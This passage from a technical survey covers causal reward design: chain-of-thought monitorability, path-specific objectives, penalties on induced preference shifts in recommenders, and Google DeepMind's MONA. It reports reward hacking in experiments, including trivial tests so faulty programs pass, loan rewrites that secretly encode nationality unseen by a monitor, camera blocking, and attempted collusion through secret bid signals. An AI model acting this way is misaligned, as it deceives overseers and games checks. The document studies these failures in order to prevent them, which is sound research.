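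On Qwen-VL, 40.0% of captions mentioned an object absent from the image with both scores, compared with 42.8% with sufficiency alone and 43.5% with necessity alone. Guo and colleagues describe the 46.0% baseline as GRPO without causal scores, but it matches the figure for the untrained model, and the baselines on two other measures also match the untrained model's figures. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from the causal scores and how much from ordinary training.

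*CFPO* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a regulariser to make a model depend on the image. It replaces the image regions that receive the most attention with an average of the whole image, then runs the policy again. The training objective rewards a large KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Adding this term raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 53.9% to 55.3% with GRPO and from 55.6% to 58.5% with DAPO. The 3.17% and 6.25% in the abstract are relative gains. An earlier method that masks random parts of the image reached 54.6% and 57.2%, so the choice of regions adds about a point.

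The results show that a dependence term can help when the designer knows what the answer should depend on. But a policy could also increase the divergence by making worse predictions when the image is degraded. CFPO also doesn't test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning.

### Training text that people monitor

People who oversee AI systems increasingly read reasoning traces, or have other models read them, to look for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a "new and fragile opportunity". The general worry is that a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write traces that look right but no longer reveal what drives its behaviour, without anyone noticing. *CoT Monitoring*, from OpenAI, suggests that developers may have to accept lower performance to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure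 directly on the reasoning.

Every reward in this section except the image regulariser applies such pressure. The CIR experiment clearly shows the danger, since its traces became less informative and acknowledged fewer hints while training rewarded their causal importance. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a way to anticipate this, by checking whether earning the reward conflicts with leaving useful information in the trace. In its example, a length penalty forces a model that tracks coin flips to use abbreviations that a reader can't interpret. By this standard, CIR conflicts with monitoring when it favours traces that leave out content, and Adding Mistakes does when it discourages correcting mistakes openly. CRoS conflicts less, because it doesn't directly favour omitting anything.

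*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a flawed outcome reward alone can make traces less useful for monitoring, even when the reward leaves the trace out. Its remedy is to infer a description of what the reward favours and train the model to state it in its reasoning. The Stanford team's worked examples may be a safer remedy for empty traces, since they improve the reasoning before reinforcement learning begins and add no reward for the text of the trace.

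Another option is to reward the policy for reasoning that lets a monitor detect its behaviour. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a frozen monitor model reads the trace without the final answer and predicts whether the response shows a target behaviour, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer. The policy earns 4 points if the monitor correctly detects the behaviour, loses 2 if the monitor is wrong, and earns nothing if the monitor correctly finds no such behaviour. On its own, this reward is higher for openly giving a wrong answer than for giving a right one. The set-up has no separate reward for accuracy and, according to the paper, nothing in it guarantees that accuracy is preserved.

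No training reward's own score can show whether monitoring still works. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards traces for the information they carry about the answer, keeps safety labels and the monitor's verdicts out of training, and includes a control run that simply rewards longer traces. That control is particularly useful because CIR and SR both rose with trace length in the Stanford experiments. Anyone who adds one of these rewards would need similar held-out tests, including a count of how often hints change the answer without the trace mentioning them.

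## Forbidding some causal routes to reward

An agent can have accurate causal beliefs and honest reasoning and still game its reward, like the warehouse robot that blocks its sensor. Suppose a website trains a system to choose a newsletter for each reader, and rewards it for clicks. The system correctly predicts that a politics newsletter will make many readers more partisan, and that partisan readers click more. It states this in its reasoning trace and sends the newsletter for that reason. A causal term that targets beliefs or reasoning traces would not discourage this behaviour.

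To discourage a system from changing its readers, designers can change which effects of its actions count towards its reward, without altering what it knows. More accurate beliefs would make the system better at changing its readers, and a bonus for influence would further reward it for doing so. Keeping it ignorant is also unlikely to work, because an agent that copes with many changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

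### What an agent gains from control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs where some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others its utilities, the quantities that training maximises. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. In the newsletter example, one route runs directly from the newsletter to clicks, because readers click on what already interests them. Another runs from the newsletter to the reader's political outlook, and from there to clicks. The table gives invented numbers for ten issues.

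| Newsletter | Chance the reader becomes partisan | Clicks if not partisan | Clicks if partisan | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 10% | 6 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Politics | 60% | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if its utility depends on the influence that its decision has on $X$. Formally, there must be a decision $d$ such that, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

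$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\big]$$

where $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent observes. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ behaved as it would have under $d$, while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. The optimal policy here sends the politics newsletter and earns 7.0 clicks. If the reader's outlook had developed as it would have with the gardening newsletter, the politics newsletter would have earned only $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 9 = 4.5$. The system therefore has a control incentive on the reader's outlook, worth 2.5 clicks.

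Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility. A designer can check for this path before training without knowing any numerical values, but cannot tell from the diagram alone how strong the incentive is. For a system that recommends posts, they suggest basing the reward on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through the user's opinions. The model has to predict clicks on each post as if the user had seen only that post, because otherwise its predictions would include the effect of earlier posts on the user.

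*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions. An intention concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas a control incentive concerns what an optimal policy would gain or lose through the variable. The diagrams are still in use, for instance in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). However, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that the analysis is descriptive. It identifies the incentives that follow from a given graph, but someone still has to change the objective.

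### Optimising only the permitted effects

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the analysis into a training objective. The designer first specifies the "delicate" part of the environment, $Z$, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Political opinions qualify because there is no agreed ranking of them, and a market price may qualify because the law forbids deliberate attempts to move it. The mechanism that calculates the reward also qualifies, because it may no longer penalise tampering after an agent has altered it.

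The designer then chooses a default action $\bar a$ and works out how $Z$ would have developed after it. The agent chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, a,\, Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy for later actions and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the value that $Z$ would have taken under the default. Every other variable responds to the real action. No choice of $a$ can change $Z_{\bar a}$, so the agent gains nothing by influencing $Z$.

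In the newsletter example, the default is to send nothing, and 10% of readers become partisan anyway. Under the path-specific objective, the gardening newsletter still scores 5.7, but the politics newsletter scores 4.5 instead of the 7.0 it gets under the ordinary objective, so the system selects gardening rather than politics. The system still predicts that politics would make readers more partisan, but the objective excludes the extra clicks that would result.

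Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary agent does this and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long way and earns 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. When the researchers made this agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, which raised its average return to 1.43.

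Designers can set the default by simulating a trusted policy, writing down a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or freezing $Z$ at its current value. Several older proposals are special cases. For example, *Human Control* (2023) describes "causal indifference", in which an agent prepares for a possible shutdown instruction, but its objective ignores any effect the agent has on the chance of receiving one. The agent therefore has no reason to provoke or prevent the instruction.

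### Leaving a variable alone and keeping it unchanged

Removing the incentive to change something does not prevent the agent from changing it. Suppose the website adds a local news newsletter that makes 40% of readers partisan. The newsletter earns 7 clicks from non-partisan readers and 5 from partisan ones. The table compares the two objectives with a third, equal to the ordinary expected clicks minus 3 times the increase in the chance that the reader becomes partisan.

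| Newsletter | Ordinary | Path-specific | Ordinary with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5.7 | 5.7 | **5.7** |
| Politics | **7.0** | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Local news | 6.2 | **6.8** | 5.3 |

Each objective selects a different newsletter. The path-specific system sends local news, which makes four times as many readers partisan as sending nothing would. This change reduces clicks by 0.6 per reader, but the system's objective excludes both losses and gains that result from it.

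Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be *stable*, meaning that actions taken without a motive to change it seldom do harm. They compare this to the difference between safety and security in software. For example, making people type a repository's name before they delete it prevents accidents but not sabotage. Their method suits variables that are already safe from accidents but not from deliberate manipulation.

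Their main experiment used a variable that was not stable, users' preferences. They simulated recommenders for 10 types of user and 10 types of article, with users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. Scoring the recommenders with a path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they like, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

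A penalty on change does discourage side effects, as the right-hand column of the table shows. This is the approach of impact measures, which charge an agent for altering its environment whatever its reason. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, apply it to preferences. They train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change its users. They then train the recommender to maximise

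$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}})\Big]$$

The three terms measure how engaging the user's chosen items are according to, respectively, the user's current preferences $u_t$, their initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The experiments weight the three terms equally, so $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are effectively 1.

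| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |

The penalty reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The rise in the sum is unsurprising because training optimised it directly. More encouragingly, when recommenders were trained only against the learned model of users and tested on the true simulated users, the one trained with the penalty scored 15.52 and the one trained without it scored 3.36. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them so that a recommender would benefit from manipulating them.

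Unlike a path-specific objective, this one can reward the recommender for keeping users' preferences as they were. Users choose items according to their *current* preferences, and the recommender gets more reward if those choices also suit their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that actively tries to hold preferences static, and combine several measures partly for this reason.

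Suppose an election would make half the readers partisan even if the website sent them nothing. A system penalised for any departure from readers' original outlook has an incentive to distract them from the election. A path-specific system with an accurate forecast as its default would score each newsletter on the assumption that half the readers will be partisan. Politics then scores 6.5, local news 6.0 and gardening 4.5, so the system sends the politics newsletter. It adapts to the change in its readers but gains nothing by causing or preventing it.

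### Cutting every route through the future

A path-specific objective protects only the variables that somebody has named. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a study from Google DeepMind, take a broader approach. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

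$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big[\,r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\,\big]$$

In an ordinary agent's influence diagram, a path runs from each action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, later rewards do not count as utilities for the current action, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the incentive on later states and rewards disappears. The action still affects the future, but MONA cuts the route in the training objective by not using later rewards to reinforce earlier actions. An incentive remains on the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval score, so the agent can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

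They tested MONA in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

| Task | Result of ordinary training | Result of MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests so simple that faulty programs pass | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewrite | Rewrites that secretly encode nationality | Decisions that do not depend on nationality |
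| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

The programming and loan tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the programming task, an AI judge scored the tests for correctness but not coverage, and this score had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program passes half of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ordinary training credits the thorough tests with $0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59$ and the trivial ones with $0.08 + 1 = 1.08$, so it reinforces the trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 and reinforces the thorough tests. If the judge gave the trivial tests 0.95, MONA would reinforce the trivial tests, as ordinary training does. Its success depends on the approval score not favouring the first step of the hack.

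In the loan data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on that tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. In one run, they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the agent still encoded nationality indirectly. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. If so, reasoning can become misleading even when nobody trains against a monitor.

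The camera task closely resembles the warehouse robot that parks a crate in front of its sensor. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed released data from a version with neural networks trained by PPO. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and exploited this in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This is strong evidence, but only about one small grid world. MONA also removed the behaviour when training began from a policy that already blocked the camera, so its success does not depend on the agent never discovering the hack.

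A fourth environment, in which agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including secret signals in their bids, but settled on competitive bidding under both ordinary training and MONA, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

### What MONA costs

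MONA rules out unexpected good strategies as well as bad ones. An overseer is unlikely to approve of a brilliant plan that no human understands, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced the Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37", which at first looked like a blunder. In theory, MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval score equals the value of the next state under the best policy, and it does at least as well as an expert if the score equals the value under the expert's policy. But nobody has such scores for hard tasks. In 2025 the researchers judged that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

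Designers can recover some performance by also counting rewards from the next few steps. In the camera task, a longer horizon made the agent more likely to find the hack, but it also helped when the approval score was noisy. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. However, adding a single step to the horizon can make the result much worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short horizon also does not rule out multi-step hacks, because an agent may take the first step of one for an unrelated reason.

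Approval has to come from a judgement about whether the action looks sensible, made without seeing what it leads to. Letting a frozen copy of the agent finish the task and scoring the result restores the causal path that MONA was meant to cut. In the loan experiment, this scoring method brought the hack back, because the agent learned to produce rewrites whose tone swayed the frozen copy.

Heath replaced the ideal approval score in the camera task with a more realistic one from trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent did not hack, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore does not show whether learned approval would be safe in a competent agent.

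### Diagrams, defaults and estimates

Path-specific objectives depend heavily on the default. In the original newsletter example, the path-specific system switches from local news to politics if the designer believes more than 43% of readers would become partisan anyway. A designer who mistakenly assumes 50% gets a system that sends the politics newsletter, even though the objective contains no incentive to make readers partisan.

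A correct forecast would not settle which preferences ought to count. In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so a recommender loses 100 points for showing him one. Once he believes them, it gains 100 points for each. A system that maximises his total satisfaction over a long enough period, judged by the preferences he holds at each moment, will convert him. Judging every outcome by his initial preferences prevents this, but if he already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns those preferences, the optimal policy is to keep him a believer.

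Optimising for a user's initial preferences can also cause those preferences to change. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become one, and he then regrets it. Using the preferences that people would develop without the system, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose, has the same weakness. It also gives the system no incentive to help people develop better preferences, which matters for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change its user.

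A shorter horizon is not a general solution either. It removes some incentives, such as the incentive to convert Bob at an initial loss, but it strengthens the incentive to use clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses readers' trust only later. MONA can avoid this only if the approval score reflects the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each one either permitted undesirable influence or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

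Even with the right default, the effects can be impossible to measure. Suppose a reader who enjoys today's newsletter visits the website more often. More visits bring more clicks, which is a permitted effect, but they also expose the reader to more politics, which contributes to the forbidden effect. To calculate the path-specific objective, the designer needs to know how the reader would behave if they visited more often but their outlook developed as if they visited less. Experiments do not settle this kind of counterfactual question, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that, for effects beyond a single step, answering it requires further assumptions or a simulator. An approximation still removes the incentive as long as the imputed value of $Z$ does not depend on the agent's action, but it may lead the agent to select the wrong newsletter.

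Someone also has to draw the causal diagram, which is fairly easy for the parts that designers build themselves, such as the route from a sensor to the reward, but much harder for people's beliefs, which are difficult even to observe. If the diagram omits a variable, the route through that variable stays open. For example, if the website protects readers' political outlook but not their anxiety, and anxious readers also click more, the system still has an incentive to make them anxious. MONA needs less of this knowledge because it cuts the routes through all later states, whether or not anyone has listed them.

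*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw their own influence diagrams, consult them before acting and revise them as they learn more. The diagram could help an agent notice a harmful side effect, and people can inspect it. But the method works through the prompt and does not change the training objective. If training has already rewarded the newsletter system for making readers partisan, an accurate diagram might just as easily help it make them partisan.
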